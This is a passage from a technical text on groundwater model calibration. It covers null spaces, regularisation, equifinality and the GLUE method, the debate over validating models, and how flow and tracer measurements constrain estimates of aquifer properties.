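The Jacobian, the table of each observation's response to each parameter, extends this analysis to any number of wells and parameters. For small changes, the change in the heads is J δb, where J is the Jacobian and δb is the change in the parameters. The singular value decomposition factors the table as

J = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each column of U is a pattern of changes in the observed heads. A step of length one in direction vᵢ changes the heads by sᵢ times the pattern uᵢ, where the singular value sᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of S. Directions with a singular value of zero leave every observed head unchanged and span the null space. The other directions span the solution space.

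There cannot be more nonzero singular values than observations, so 12 heads determine at most 12 combinations of parameters, however many parameters the model has. The solution space usually has far fewer dimensions than the model has parameters, according to *Subspace methods*, part of the manual for the widely used calibration program PEST.

In the two-zone example, the decomposition gives two directions. The null direction, (1, 1), multiplies both conductivities by the same factor, and its singular value of zero makes the problem non-unique. The other direction, (1, −1), changes the ratio of the conductivities, and its singular value is 3.5 metres when the ratio is 1 but only 0.14 metres when it is 100. The error in the estimate is the error in the reading divided by the singular value, so a small singular value makes the problem unstable. The same misreading produces an error about 25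 times as large at a ratio of 100 as at a ratio of 1.

The null space grows quickly when the model has more detail than the wells can resolve. If we divide each zone of the example in half, keep the single well in the middle, and start with all four conductivities equal, we have four unknowns and one reading, which leaves three independent null directions. In the first, all four conductivities rise together. In the second, the first conductivity rises while the second falls, and in the third, the third rises while the fourth falls.

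These directions are exact only for small steps, because head depends nonlinearly on conductivity. Multiplying K₁ by 1.1 and dividing K₂ by 1.1 changes the head in the well from 5 metres to 4.99. Using a factor of 3 instead lowers it to 3.75 metres, and the model no longer fits. Some pairs of very different K₁ and K₂ still fit exactly, but they lie along a curve.

Null-space Monte Carlo is a way to explore such a curved set. The modeller calibrates the model once, computes the null space at the fitted values, and then draws many random parameter sets from the range considered plausible. The modeller subtracts the calibrated set from each one, removes the part of the difference that lies in the solution space, and adds the rest to the calibrated set. The result would fit the data as well as the original if the model were linear, but in a real model the fit gets somewhat worse and needs a few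 more calibration steps to repair. Tonkin and Doherty (2009), in *Calibration‐constrained Monte Carlo analysis of highly parameterized models using subspace techniques*, developed a method of this kind to reduce the computing needed to find many parameter sets that all fit.

### Guaranteed intervals

A finite sample can miss the most extreme parameter sets that fit, so the range it shows may be too narrow. Ramgraber and Bestuzheva (2026), in *Bounding the Null Space*, avoid sampling. They start with a broad interval for every unknown and write Darcy's law, the water budget and the observations as constraints. A program then narrows each interval by searching for the smallest and largest values of that unknown that satisfy all the constraints.

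The obstacle is that Darcy's law multiplies transmissivity T by the head gradient g, and both are unknown. This makes the set of acceptable values curved and expensive to search. Ramgraber and Bestuzheva therefore replace each product with four linear limits that enclose it. If T is at least T₀ and g is at least g₀, for instance, then (T − T₀)(g − g₀) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

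T g ≥ T₀ g + g₀ T − T₀ g₀

The other three limits follow in the same way from the remaining combinations of upper and lower bounds. The enclosed region contains every parameter set that satisfies the original constraints, but also some that don't, so the intervals can be too wide.

Their first example is a row of ten cells, each 10 metres wide, with an injection well at one end and an extraction well at the other. Transmissivity can vary a thousandfold between any two neighbouring cells, and heads must lie between 3 and 12 metres. Two exact readings put the head at 10 metres in the fourth cell and 7 metres in the seventh. The method raised the lower limits on transmissivity, because a very low value would require a larger fall in head than the readings and the initial limits allow. It did not reduce any upper limit, since a very high transmissivity between two cells is always possible if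 a low one nearby compensates for it.

The researchers compared these intervals, which took 1.2 seconds to compute, with the results of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method that samples parameter values by a random walk that visits probable values more often. After 100,000 samples, the walk covered on average about 87 per cent of each interval with an allowed head error of 0.1 metres, but only about 45 per cent with an allowed error of 0.001 metres, which is closer to the exact fit that the intervals assume. Part of this gap arises because the method is designed to represent probability, so it rarely samples improbable extremes. But a regulator needs those extremes to show that pumping is safe under every acceptable set of aquifer properties.

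The method at first failed in two dimensions. On a grid of 25 cells with a source in one corner, a sink in the opposite corner, one known head in the centre and a single unknown transmissivity, it did not narrow the range of the unknown heads or the transmissivity. The linear limits allowed solutions in which water flows towards higher head and can therefore circulate in a loop. Darcy's law rules this out, because the head would have to fall all the way round the loop and end where it started. Specifying the direction of flow across each cell face gave useful limits on the heads. The transmissivity kept its full hundredfold range even in a reference calculation that did not need the linear limits, so the data were insufficient to narrow it.

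The largest example covers five days of flow on a grid of hexagonal cells, with three observation wells, a recharge zone and a pumping well that starts on the second day. The limits on head narrowed most, while those on transmissivity narrowed only slightly and those on storage did not narrow. The recharge cells kept their initial range while recharge was active. The calculation took 71.7 hours on 16 processor cores, although most of the improvement came in the first five of 25 rounds.

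The guarantee holds only under the assumptions that go into the calculation. In the last example, Ramgraber and Bestuzheva took the flow directions from a simulation with mid-range properties and used heads from the same simulation as observations, so the two could not conflict. At a real site, a wrong flow direction could exclude the true aquifer. Separate intervals also lose information about how properties vary together. In the two-zone example, the well fixes the ratio of K₁ to K₂ exactly, but their intervals could both remain wide and would not show that the two must rise and fall together.

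### How modellers obtain a single answer

Many modellers still want one parameter set, because they can run it, map it and base a decision on it. Regularisation supplies the missing constraints. The PEST manual divides the methods into manual simplification, subspace methods and Tikhonov regularisation, and groundwater modellers generally use all three.

To simplify a model manually, the modeller usually groups its parts into zones, reducing the number of parameters until the data determine all of them. In the four-part example, the modeller could assume that the four conductivities are in a known geological ratio, or that the first two match and the last two match. The second assumption leaves two unknowns and restores the original problem, so the modeller must also fix one value to get a unique answer.

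Zones make the calculation stable, but it can still give wrong values if the zones are wrong. Yeh and colleagues quote a warning from the hydrologists Dennis McLaughlin and Lloyd Townley that calibration may need unrealistic values to achieve a good fit if the zone boundaries are in the wrong places. A zone's conductivity then compensates for a feature the model lacks. That may do little harm when the forecast resembles the calibration data, but it can cause errors in a different kind of forecast.

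Subspace methods keep the detailed parameters but estimate only the combinations of them that lie in the solution space. Combinations in the null space stay at their starting values. Modellers commonly also leave out directions with very small singular values, because estimates along them would be mostly amplified noise.

Tikhonov regularisation, named after the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, instead adds a penalty to the misfit Φ that calibration minimises:

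Φ(b) + μ² Σⱼ (bⱼ − bⱼ⁰)²

Here bⱼ⁰ is a preferred value for parameter bⱼ, and μ sets how strongly the calculation favours it. The penalty can also apply to differences between neighbouring parameters, which favours a smooth field. Ackerer and colleagues trace the penalty's use in hydrogeology to 1971 work by Yves Emsellem and Ghislain de Marsily, who added a smoothing term to exclude arbitrary jumps in transmissivity between stream tubes that are consistent with the heads.

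A prior can have the same mathematical form as a penalty. Suppose the modeller expects each parameter to be normally distributed around bⱼ⁰ with standard deviation σ, and the measurement errors are also normally distributed. If μ² = 1/σ², the parameter set that minimises the penalised sum is then the most probable one. The justification differs, because a prior expresses a belief about the aquifer, whereas a modeller may choose a smoothness penalty only because it yields a stable answer.

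The two-zone example shows both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose the preferred conductivity is 1 metre a day in each zone, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and the reading has a standard error of 0.1 metres. The penalised calculation gives the following ratios.

| Head reading | K₁/K₂ from the reading alone | K₁/K₂ with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 9.80 m | 49 | 45 |
| 9.90 m | 99 | 75 |
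| 10.00 m | no finite value | 145 |

The penalty makes the estimate much less sensitive to error, and even a reading of 10 metres gives an answer, but a correct reading now gives a ratio that is too low. The penalty also makes the scale unique, but the preferred values alone determine it. If the true conductivities are 100 and 1, the penalised estimates for a reading of 9.90 metres are 8.7 and 0.12. The model misses the head by 3 centimetres but underestimates the flow by a factor of about nine.

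PEST's *Regularisation* warns that "unique" does not mean "correct". Under certain conditions, a well-chosen regularisation can put each forecast at the centre of its range of possible values, which keeps the potential error as small as the data allow, but that range may still be very wide. Carrera and Neuman found that prior information makes the problem better behaved but cannot guarantee uniqueness and stability in every case.

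### Local values become averages

A short derivation shows what a regularised estimate actually measures. Treat the model as linear, let b stand for the true parameters' departures from their preferred values, and let y stand for the resulting departures in the observed heads. With measurement errors e, and with every observation divided by its standard error,

y = J b + e

The estimate that minimises the misfit plus the Tikhonov penalty is

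b̂ = G y, where G = (JᵀJ + μ²I)⁻¹Jᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

b̂ = R b + G e, where R = G J

R is the resolution matrix, and each of its rows contains the weights of the true parameters in one estimated parameter. If R were the identity matrix, each estimate would depend only on its own true value. In general, each estimate depends on many other true values too, so the conductivity that calibration assigns to a point is a weighted combination of true conductivities from a wider area. Hydrologists usually call this an average, although some weights can be negative and the weights need not add up to one.

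The singular value decomposition shows which details survive:

R = Σᵢ [sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + μ²)] vᵢvᵢᵀ

The factor in brackets is close to one for directions that strongly affect the heads, small for directions that affect them weakly, and zero in the null space.

The four-part example makes the weights easy to check. With equal starting conductivities, one exact reading and a very weak penalty, the estimate for the first part is

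b̂₁ = ¼(b₁ + b₂ − b₃ − b₄)

If the first part is really 10 per cent more conductive than expected and the others are as expected, the calibrated model raises the first two parts by about 2.4 per cent and lowers the other two by about the same amount. It fits the well but spreads one local feature over the whole aquifer. Wells at all three interfaces would raise the first part's own weight from 0.25 to 0.75. The remaining loss comes from the unknown overall scale, so a measured flow would help but a fourth head reading would not.

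Subtracting the truth from the estimate separates two sources of error:

b̂ − b = (R − I) b + G e

The term (R − I)b is the detail that regularisation removes, and Ge is the effect of measurement error. A weaker penalty preserves more detail but amplifies the noise. Even with perfect measurements and hardly any penalty, the estimate lacks the part of b in the null space.

Whether this matters depends on the forecast. If g lists how strongly a forecast responds to each parameter, the forecast's error is gᵀ(b̂ − b). A forecast of head near an existing well may depend almost entirely on parameter combinations that the heads already determine. A travel time depends on the conductivities along a particular path, and much of that detail may lie in the null space. Methods for estimating such errors therefore need to limit the null-space parameters with something other than the calibration data.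 *Efficient nonlinear predictive error variance for highly parameterized models* adds such a limit to an older method for models with few parameters.

### A well-calibrated model with the wrong travel time

Catherine Moore and John Doherty studied this loss in *The Cost of Uniqueness in Groundwater Model Calibration* (2006). They used a synthetic aquifer so they knew the true conductivity everywhere and could compare it with the calibrated conductivity.

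They represented conductivity with pilot points, a method that Ghislain de Marsily had introduced in 1978 as an alternative to zones. Calibration estimates the conductivity at each point, and statistical interpolation fills in the values between them. A model can have far more pilot points than wells, in which case regularisation has to constrain the values that the heads don't determine.

The estimated conductivity at any point was a weighted average of the true values over a much larger area, with weights that depended on the layout of the wells. Some areas contributed so little to any estimate that a patch of unusual conductivity there would have been almost impossible to detect.

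Moore and Doherty calibrated the model with zones as well as with a penalty, and both methods removed detail from the estimated field. They warn that a model can therefore seem well calibrated and still make wrong forecasts.

This can happen even when the fit is perfect. Suppose the two bands of sand between lakes in the previous section are equally wide, with conductivities of 10 and 50 metres a day, and the modeller measures the total flow but assumes that the sand is uniform. A conductivity of 30 then reproduces both the heads and the flow exactly, so the modeller cannot tell from the fit that the assumption is wrong. The model forecasts that a pollutant will take about nine years to cross from one lake to the other, but in the more conductive band it takes only five and a half.

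Moore and Doherty point out another problem with judging a calibration by its misfit. A simplified model cannot reproduce every effect of the true conductivity field, so it may miss the heads in neighbouring wells by similar amounts in the same direction. A sum of squares with a separate weight for each well treats those misses as independent. Two wells affected by the same missing feature then count as two pieces of evidence, which can make the modeller too confident in the fitted values.

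The size of the forecast error depends on the site and the forecast, but the averaging occurs wherever a model has fewer independent observations than parameters. Using zones instead of a penalty changes which details are lost, but neither method can recover the lost details from the same heads.

### Geological descriptions as prior information

A prior based on independent evidence could supply some of the missing detail. Drillers and geologists often record such evidence in words, for example that a layer of sand lies at a certain height. In *Geological text descriptions in ill-posed inverse problems*, Saito, Otake and colleagues (2026) tested whether, and under what conditions, written descriptions improve estimates of conductivity.

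They generated 18,000 vertical cross-sections, each a metre square, and computed the steady heads in them, adding no measurement error. There were six types of section. In four, the sand formed a definite shape within clay: an inclined band, a winding channel, three lenses or up to four horizontal layers. The "random" type was an irregular patchwork of sand and clay, and in the "continuous" type conductivity varied smoothly. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of each section from known facts, such as the height and thickness of every layer.

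The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the conductivity field from the heads and the description. They trained a second network without descriptions and a third with only the type of section in place of the description. They trained each network ten times from different starting points and tested it with heads from 4 to 4,096 locations. Sand and clay had the same conductivities throughout the data, so the networks could learn the overall scale of conductivity from training, which steady heads cannot determine.

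Descriptions helped most in sections with horizontal layers and water flowing along them. The heads in these sections do not depend on where the layers lie, as with the two bands of sand between lakes. Adding head readings therefore hardly changed the error, while the descriptions supplied the missing positions. When the water flowed across the layers, the heads depended on the layers' positions, and the error dropped sharply once there were enough readings.

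The text also helped when heads were sparse. With readings only at the four corners, where the boundary conditions already fixed the heads, the full description gave a lower error than the type alone for all six types and in all ten training runs. With more readings, the details in the text still helped on average for the four geometric types, but they increased the average error for the random and continuous types at most densities. The descriptions of those two types gave only general statistics, such as the share of clay, and not the locations of the patches.

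Descriptions reduced the average error for every type and every density of readings compared with using no text, but the benefit varied between training runs and sometimes reversed. It was also small in absolute terms for bands, channels and lenses with a complete head map, because the network without text already reconstructed them accurately. In the layered sections with flow along the layers, a network given the same facts as numbers had an average error 80.6 per cent lower than the one given sentences.

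Wrong descriptions misled the network under the same conditions where correct ones helped it most. When Saito and colleagues gave it the description of a different layered section, it placed the layers at the positions given in the text, and its error was larger than with no text. For flow along the layers, even a complete head map did not correct the mistake. For flow across them, changing the stated positions had much less effect with 256 head readings than with 64, because the larger set of readings contained evidence against the text.

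The network was trained only on accurate descriptions, so it had no examples from which to learn that a description can be wrong. Nobody has yet tested it on real drilling records, which can be incomplete or contradictory. If water flows along the layers, steady heads cannot reveal an error in the layers' recorded positions, so a hydrogeologist who doubts the record needs another borehole or heads measured when water flows across the layers.

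## Equifinality: many acceptable models and their different forecasts

Many different models of a hydrological system usually fit the observations acceptably, and the data give no easy way to reject them. Instead of choosing a single best model, a modeller can keep all the acceptable ones and compare their forecasts. Beven (2005) argues for this approach in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, and holds that an estimate of a forecast's uncertainty should take all the acceptable models into account.

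The developmental biologist Hans Driesch introduced the word equifinality for cases in which a system can reach the same end state by different routes. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the founder of general systems theory, adopted the term, and geomorphologists used it for similar landforms with different histories. According to *Equifinality and Flux Mapping* (Khatami, Peel and colleagues, 2019), Beven first used the term in hydrology in 1975 and developed the idea into an approach to evaluating models in 1993.

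Equifinality is looser than exact non-uniqueness because equifinal models only have to fit well enough, so their number depends on the modeller's standard. Beven describes a 1968 search in which the geophysicist Frank Press tested five million random models of the Earth's interior against the planet's mass, its moment of inertia and seismic measurements. Six passed, and Press discarded three of those as implausible. Van Straten and Keesman, who modelled algae in a lake, had to widen their acceptance limits by 50 per cent before any version of their simplest model passed.

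Equifinality also covers models with different structures, such as different layers, boundaries or processes. Khatami and colleagues add that acceptable models can differ in their starting conditions, input data, internal flows and measure of fit. They cite Ebel and Loague, who simulated one catchment under five sets of initial and boundary conditions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, the five versions scored between 0.66 and 0.82 for streamflow. When Ebel and Loague compared the simulated water pressure in the ground with measurements at three places, four of the versions scored below zero. The fifth did not, but its streamflow score of 0.76 was not the highest.

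### Two explanations for one drawdown curve

In a uniform aquifer of unlimited extent, the drawdown around a pumping well keeps growing. If the drawdown levels off during a test, the well has begun to draw on another source of water. That source could be a river that holds the head constant along its course, or a neighbouring layer that leaks water into the aquifer over a wide area.

With a long, straight river, the Theis equation becomes

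s = Q/(4πT) · [W(u) − W(u′)], where u′ = r′²S/(4Tt)

Here r′ is the distance from the observation well to the mirror image of the pumping well on the far side of the river. The second term is the rise in head that an imaginary well at that point would cause if it injected water at the rate Q. With a leaky layer instead, the drawdown eventually settles at

s = Q/(2πT) · K₀(r/B), where B = √(Tb′/K′)

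K₀ is a standard function that decreases with distance, and b′ and K′ are the thickness and conductivity of the leaky layer. The formula assumes that the layer stores no water and that the head on its other side stays constant.

In the earlier pumping test, the aquifer has T = 500 square metres a day and S = 0.0001, and the well pumps 1,000 cubic metres a day. Without another source of water, the drawdown at an observation well 100 metres away is 1.12 metres after one day and still growing. The drawdown levels off at 0.73 metres if a river runs 500 metres from both wells, or if there is no river but water leaks into the aquifer through a 10-metre layer with a conductivity of 0.0064 metres a day. The river and leakage curves stay within 2 centimetres of each other throughout the test, and adjusting T and S might bring them even closer.

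The two models nevertheless lead to different decisions. If the source is the river, the well will eventually take all of its 1,000 cubic metres a day from it, whereas if the source is the leaky layer, the water comes from whatever lies beyond that layer. The models also predict different drawdowns elsewhere. At 400 metres from the well, the final drawdown in the river model is 0.13 metres towards the river and 0.40 metres on the opposite side, while in the leakage model it is 0.32 metres at both points.

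### The GLUE method

In 1992 Beven and Andrew Binley published Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE), a procedure for working with many acceptable models. The modeller sets a range for each parameter, draws many parameter sets at random from those ranges and runs the model with each one. The modeller then scores each run by how closely it matches the observations and rejects those that score below a chosen threshold. Beven calls the remaining models "behavioural". The modeller makes a forecast with each of them and weights it by its score, which gives a range of forecasts instead of a single value. The same selection can include runs from several model structures.

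In the aquifer with two zones and a single well between them, suppose the well reads 8 metres. The modeller samples both conductivities between 0.1 and 100 metres a day and accepts any run that puts the head between 7.5 and 8.5 metres. The head depends only on the ratio of the conductivities, so the acceptable runs are those in which K₁ is between 3 and about 5.7 times K₂. Under a triangular scoring rule, one of those Beven suggests, a run that matches the reading exactly gets a weight of 1, a run at either limit gets 0, and a run halfway to a limit gets 0.5.

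The modeller might forecast what the head in the well would be if the upstream head rose from 10 to 12 metres. Every head in the aquifer would rise by a fifth, so all the accepted runs give a value between 9.0 and 10.2 metres. Their forecasts of the flow through the aquifer differ far more. Even among the runs that match the reading exactly, the largest flow is 250 times the smallest.

### The dispute over informal likelihoods

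Statisticians object to the way GLUE assigns weights. In statistics, the likelihood of a parameter set is the probability of the observed data if that parameter set is correct. In the simplest case, where the errors are independent and normally distributed with constant variance σ², the likelihood after n observations is proportional to

(σ²)^(−n/2)

Suppose the errors of two parameter sets have variances of 1.0 and 1.1. With 10 observations, the first set is 1.6 times as likely as the second. With 1,000 observations and the same variances, it is about 5 × 10²⁰ times as likely, so the second set has almost no influence on the forecast. GLUE also allows informal scores, such as 1/σ², which gives the first set 1.1 times the weight of the second regardless of the number of observations.

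Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini argued in 2006 that informal scores make GLUE incoherent because they break the rules for combining probabilities. In the example, scoring the two halves of the data separately and multiplying the results would give the first parameter set 1.21 times the weight of the second, while scoring all the data at once gives it 1.1 times the weight. The weights therefore depend on how the modeller divides the data, and collecting more data does not reduce the uncertainty as it should. In 2008 Jery Stedinger and colleagues tested GLUE on a rainfall model simple enough for them to calculate the correct uncertainty exactly. GLUE gave the wrong uncertainty with an informal score but worked with the correct likelihood.

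Beven had already replied to critics who made similar points. Modellers can use a formal likelihood in GLUE where they can justify one, but the formal theory assumes that the model's structure is correct and that its errors behave like measurement errors. In real applications the errors drift, vary in size and depend on one another, and the best parameter set usually changes with the calibration period. A ratio of 5 × 10²⁰ between two parameter sets therefore implies far more confidence than the evidence supports, since both sets belong to a model that is wrong in some respects.

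The critics are right that a range built from informal scores is not a probability, and a water authority should not read it as one. Their remedy works only if someone can describe the errors correctly, which is hardest when the model's structure is in doubt. In the manifesto, Beven proposes setting limits around each observation before running the model, wide enough to allow for measurement error and for the difference between what the instrument measures and what the model computes. The modeller rejects any run that falls outside the limits at any point. If every run is rejected, something is wrong with the model or the data. Beven acknowledges that nobody has an objective rule for setting the limits.

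### Freyberg's exercise

In 1988 David Freyberg published the results of an exercise in which nine groups of graduate students calibrated a model of the same synthetic aquifer. *Revisiting "An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction" After 30 Years* (Hunt, Fienen and White, 2019) describes the exercise and repeats it with modern methods. The aquifer had a single layer, a river, six pumping wells, uniform recharge and steady heads. The students knew its outline, its boundaries, the pumping rates and how the river exchanged water with the ground, and they had error-free heads from 16 observation wells. They did not know the recharge rate or the conductivities, and they knew the aquifer's thickness only at the wells.

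The groups had to forecast the heads in the six pumping wells after the river channel was lined, which would cut its exchange of water with the aquifer by 99%. They matched the observed heads with typical errors of 0.06 to 0.37 metres, but their forecasts were wrong by 1.26 to 7.96 metres. The quality of the fit was unrelated to the quality of the forecast. The group with the best forecast had divided the aquifer into a few uniform zones, while the group with the worst had adjusted the conductivity cell by cell and achieved the closest fit.

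Hunt and colleagues rebuilt the aquifer and began with the simplest possible model, which had one conductivity and one recharge rate. They ran an automatic calibration from four starting points and got conductivities between 9.4 and 13.2 metres a day and recharge rates between 0.00023 and 0.00032, all with nearly the same misfit. The ratio of the two parameters varied by only about 3 per cent. The model included known pumping rates, so multiplying both parameters by the same number must have changed the heads slightly, but not enough for the calibration to settle on one pair. The forecasts differed much more, and the error grew with the estimated recharge. Before the lining, most of the aquifer's water had drained into the river.

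The researchers next gave the one-zone model a preferred conductivity of 5 metres a day, a value that might have come from a pumping test. They then replaced that preference with one measurement of flow. Finally, they kept the flow measurement and replaced the single zone with 70 pilot points, with and without a penalty that favoured a uniform conductivity. The pilot-point results in the table come from a version with an improved estimate of the aquifer's base.

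| Model | Typical error in fitted heads (m) | Typical error in forecast heads (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Student groups, 1988 | 0.06–0.37 | 1.26–7.96 |
| One zone, heads only | 0.48–0.49 | 2.52–4.11 |
| One zone, preferred conductivity | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| One zone, measured flow | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 70 pilot points, measured flow, penalty | under 0.001 | 0.29 |
| 70 pilot points, measured flow, no penalty | under 0.001 | 1.32 |

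In the one-zone model, both the preferred conductivity and the flow measurement made the fit slightly worse and the forecast much better. The model without the penalty fitted the data most closely, but its forecast error was more than four times that of the same model with the penalty. Its conductivities ranged from 0.9 to 32.5 metres a day, although the true values lay between 2.6 and 10.4. They were compensating for the aquifer's base, which was still in the wrong place between the wells. They were not the result of fitting noise, because the observations contained none.

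A good fit still has some value, since the best forecast also came from a model that fitted almost perfectly. That model had far more parameters than the simple models that had seemed preferable from Freyberg's results. Hunt and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters matters less than how a modeller constrains them. The comparison with 1988 is not entirely fair, because the students had no measurement of flow.

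Hunt and colleagues also calculated a 95 per cent uncertainty range for each of the six forecasts. Only three of the true heads fell within the one-zone model's ranges, whereas all six fell within those of the pilot-point models. The one-zone model's ranges were too narrow because the calculation assumed that the aquifer was uniform. An uncertainty calculation treats anything the modeller doesn't adjust as perfectly known. Six forecasts in one synthetic aquifer are a small test, but any model with fixed assumptions can be overconfident for the same reason. A GLUE analysis of the river model alone, for example, would give no weight to the possibility of a leaky layer.

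### Whether anyone can validate a groundwater model

Modellers used to say they had validated a model when it reproduced a second set of observations. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) reject the word in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*. They treat a model as a hypothesis about an aquifer, which tests can refute but never prove. A correct forecast doesn't prove the model right, because a different model might have made the same forecast. In a later editorial, *Ground-water models*, Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) credit this view of scientific theories to the philosopher Karl Popper. They add that the public takes "valid" to mean "correct", whatever caveats the modeller attaches.

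One of their three field cases is the Dakota aquifer in South Dakota. *Regional Flow in the Dakota Aquifer* (Bredehoeft, Neuzil and Milly, 1983) recounts almost a century of disagreement about where the water from the aquifer's flowing wells came from. Some hydrogeologists thought it entered where the sandstone reaches the surface in the Black Hills. Others thought it was squeezed out of the sandstone itself, leaked through the layers above and below, or rose from a deeper limestone.

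Bredehoeft and colleagues first modelled a single aquifer beneath one leaky layer of shale. After they adjusted the shale's conductivity, the model reproduced the heads from before large-scale pumping surprisingly well. They then simulated 16 years of well discharge without allowing the shale to release stored water, and the computed drawdowns were far too large. The early heads could not have revealed this fault, because they were steady. The model matched the later heads only when the shale could release water, so they concluded that most of the water released from storage had come from the confining layers. The Groundwater Project's *Storage Depletion in a Thick Confining Layer* cites a later estimate that water from these layers made up about 76 per cent of what the wells had discharged by 1980.

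In a version of the improved model that divided the shale into separate layers, the conductivity of one layer and the transmissivity of a thin aquifer beneath it could rise or fall by the same factor with little effect on the heads. The overall conductivity of the shale was well determined, but only relative to an assumed conductivity for the sandstone. The estimate was also 10 to 1,000 times higher than borehole and laboratory tests had indicated. Bredehoeft and colleagues attributed the gap to fractures that the tests had missed. This is plausible, but such a gap could also be a sign that the model's structure is wrong. The team also checked the model by simulating how the flow would distribute sulfate through the aquifers, and the result agreed reasonably well with measurements.

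Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues objected to Konikow and Bredehoeft's 1992 paper the same year. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) reviews the exchange. De Marsily's group argued that Popper's view of theories was beside the point, because groundwater models rest on the conservation of mass, which nobody seriously disputes, and on Darcy's law, which works in very many cases. They said that the parameters and geometry of a particular model remain uncertain, and that testing the model on data not used in calibration can improve these or increase confidence in them, even if it never brings certainty. Konikow and Bredehoeft replied that the word "validation" was still misleading, but agreed that checking old forecasts against events was useful.

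Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary. USGS's *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) sided with Konikow and Bredehoeft and told staff to write "history matching" or "model evaluation" instead of "validation". Refsgaard and Knudsen proposed in 1996 to keep "validation" but restrict it to a model of one site whose forecasts outside its calibration period were accurate within stated limits. Andréassian separates a model's ability to predict from its ability to explain, so a model can pass as a predictor even after someone has refuted its account of the processes. This distinction suits equifinal models such as the river and leakage models. Both would pass a test of drawdown in the same observation well, but at least one would be wrong about where the water came from.

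### Forecasts checked years later

A postaudit compares an old forecast with what later happened. In *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, Konikow (1986) did this for a model of the Salt River and lower Santa Cruz River basins in central Arizona. Its developer had calibrated it in the 1960s on data from 1923 to 1964 and used it to forecast the change in water levels from 1965 to 1974. Konikow found that the forecasts correlated poorly with measurements from 77 wells. The model had consistently forecast too much decline, by an average of 73 feet (22 metres), and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 metres).

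Much of this error had nothing to do with equifinality. The forecast assumed the wrong total pumping, and that mistake was large enough to account for the average error. It did not explain the pattern of errors, because the places with the largest errors in pumping were not the places with the largest errors in water level. Konikow suspected that the model's structure also contributed to the errors, perhaps because it represented a three-dimensional aquifer in two dimensions or because it ignored land subsidence. Subsidence matters because compacting sediment releases water. Hanson (1996), in *Postaudit of head and transmissivity estimates and ground-water flow models*, estimated that ignoring subsidence could add errors of more than 40 feet (12 metres) to forecasts for Avra Valley, also in Arizona.

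*Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska* (1986) checked forecasts for 1982 that modellers had made in 1965 with an electrical analogue of the aquifer. The modellers had assumed too little net pumping, which should have made the forecast water-level declines too small. The forecast declines were too large, so the wrong pumping figures cannot explain the direction of the error.

The Arizona case also complicates the claim that tests can refute a model. A failed forecast shows that something in the calculation was wrong, but the error may be in the assumed pumping rather than in the model of the aquifer. A forecast can also fail because the data left an important parameter poorly determined, even if the model's structure is sound.

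### Which forecasts the acceptable models share

Acceptable models agree on a forecast when it depends on the same combinations of properties as the observations used to select them. In the two-zone aquifer, the acceptable models agreed on the head but not on the flow. Equifinality therefore affects forecasts least when they resemble the calibration data, most clearly for a head near an existing well under familiar pumping. Forecasts of travel time are much less reliable, as Moore and Doherty showed with a synthetic aquifer. Hunt and colleagues give the same warning about their own successful model.

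Calibrating a model to heads may not constrain its forecasts of head. Freyberg's students fitted their models to heads and then forecast heads after the river was lined. The lining changed where the water went, so the forecast depended on a recharge rate that their data had barely constrained. A change in pumping can have the same effect if it draws water from a layer whose storage had not mattered before.

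Acceptable models can also all agree and still be wrong. If they all omit subsidence or assume the same future pumping, they can share an error that the range of their forecasts will not show. For questions that stay important for decades, the USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* advises continuing to monitor the aquifer and periodically re-evaluating the model.

Modellers can expose some of these failures earlier with a harder test. In 1986 the hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed calibrating a model under one set of conditions and testing it under the opposite set, for example calibrating on dry years and testing on wet ones. The result of a test under unchanged conditions depends mostly on the combinations of properties that calibration has already determined, so even a model with the wrong structure may pass. Klemeš later told Andréassian that modellers would find excuses to avoid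 the harder tests because they knew their models would fail.

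## Measurements that narrow the range of acceptable aquifers

Steady heads leave some combinations of aquifer properties undetermined, and measuring more steady heads often doesn't help. Hydrogeologists can constrain these combinations by measuring something else, such as flow, tracers or temperature, or by pumping to change the flow and then measuring the heads again.

### Why a different kind of measurement helps

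In the aquifer with two zones and a head that drops from 10 metres to 0, suppose the two conductivities are equal. A one per cent rise in K₁ then raises the head where the zones meet by 2.5 centimetres, and a one per cent rise in K₂ lowers it by the same amount. A well at that point has the row (2.5, −2.5) in the Jacobian with respect to the logarithms of the conductivities. A second well, halfway along the first zone, has the row (1.25, −1.25). This is half the first row, so the second well adds no independent information, and neither would a well anywhere else in the aquifer.

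A one per cent rise in either conductivity increases the flow through the aquifer by half a per cent, so the row for the logarithm of the flow is (0.5, 0.5). This row is parallel to (1, 1), the null direction of the heads. A single flow measurement therefore determines the combination of conductivities that head measurements cannot, however many wells there are.

In a less regular aquifer, an extra well usually adds some information, but often not much. Yeh and colleagues quote Dennis McLaughlin and Lloyd Townley's advice that new kinds of information often improve an estimate more easily than further measurements of the same variable. A new kind of information can also greatly improve forecasts, as a single flow measurement did when Hunt and colleagues repeated Freyberg's exercise.

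### Flows, tracers and temperature

The gain in a stream or the discharge of a spring gives the total flow from the part of the aquifer that feeds it. This flow determines the overall scale of recharge and conductivity, but not how either varies from place to place. For the two bands of sand between lakes, the total flow gives only their average conductivity of 30 metres a day.

A tracer can tell the two bands apart. It is a substance that travels with the water, such as a salt, a dissolved gas or a particular isotope, and its arrival time gives the water's velocity

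v = K i/n

where i is the slope of the head and n is the porosity, the share of the material occupied by connected pores. With a porosity of 0.2, the crossing times of about 5.5 and 27 years give conductivities of 50 and 10 metres a day, but only if the porosity is known. Conductivities of 25 and 5 with a porosity of 0.1 would give the same arrival times. The total flow rules out that alternative, because it would be only half as large.

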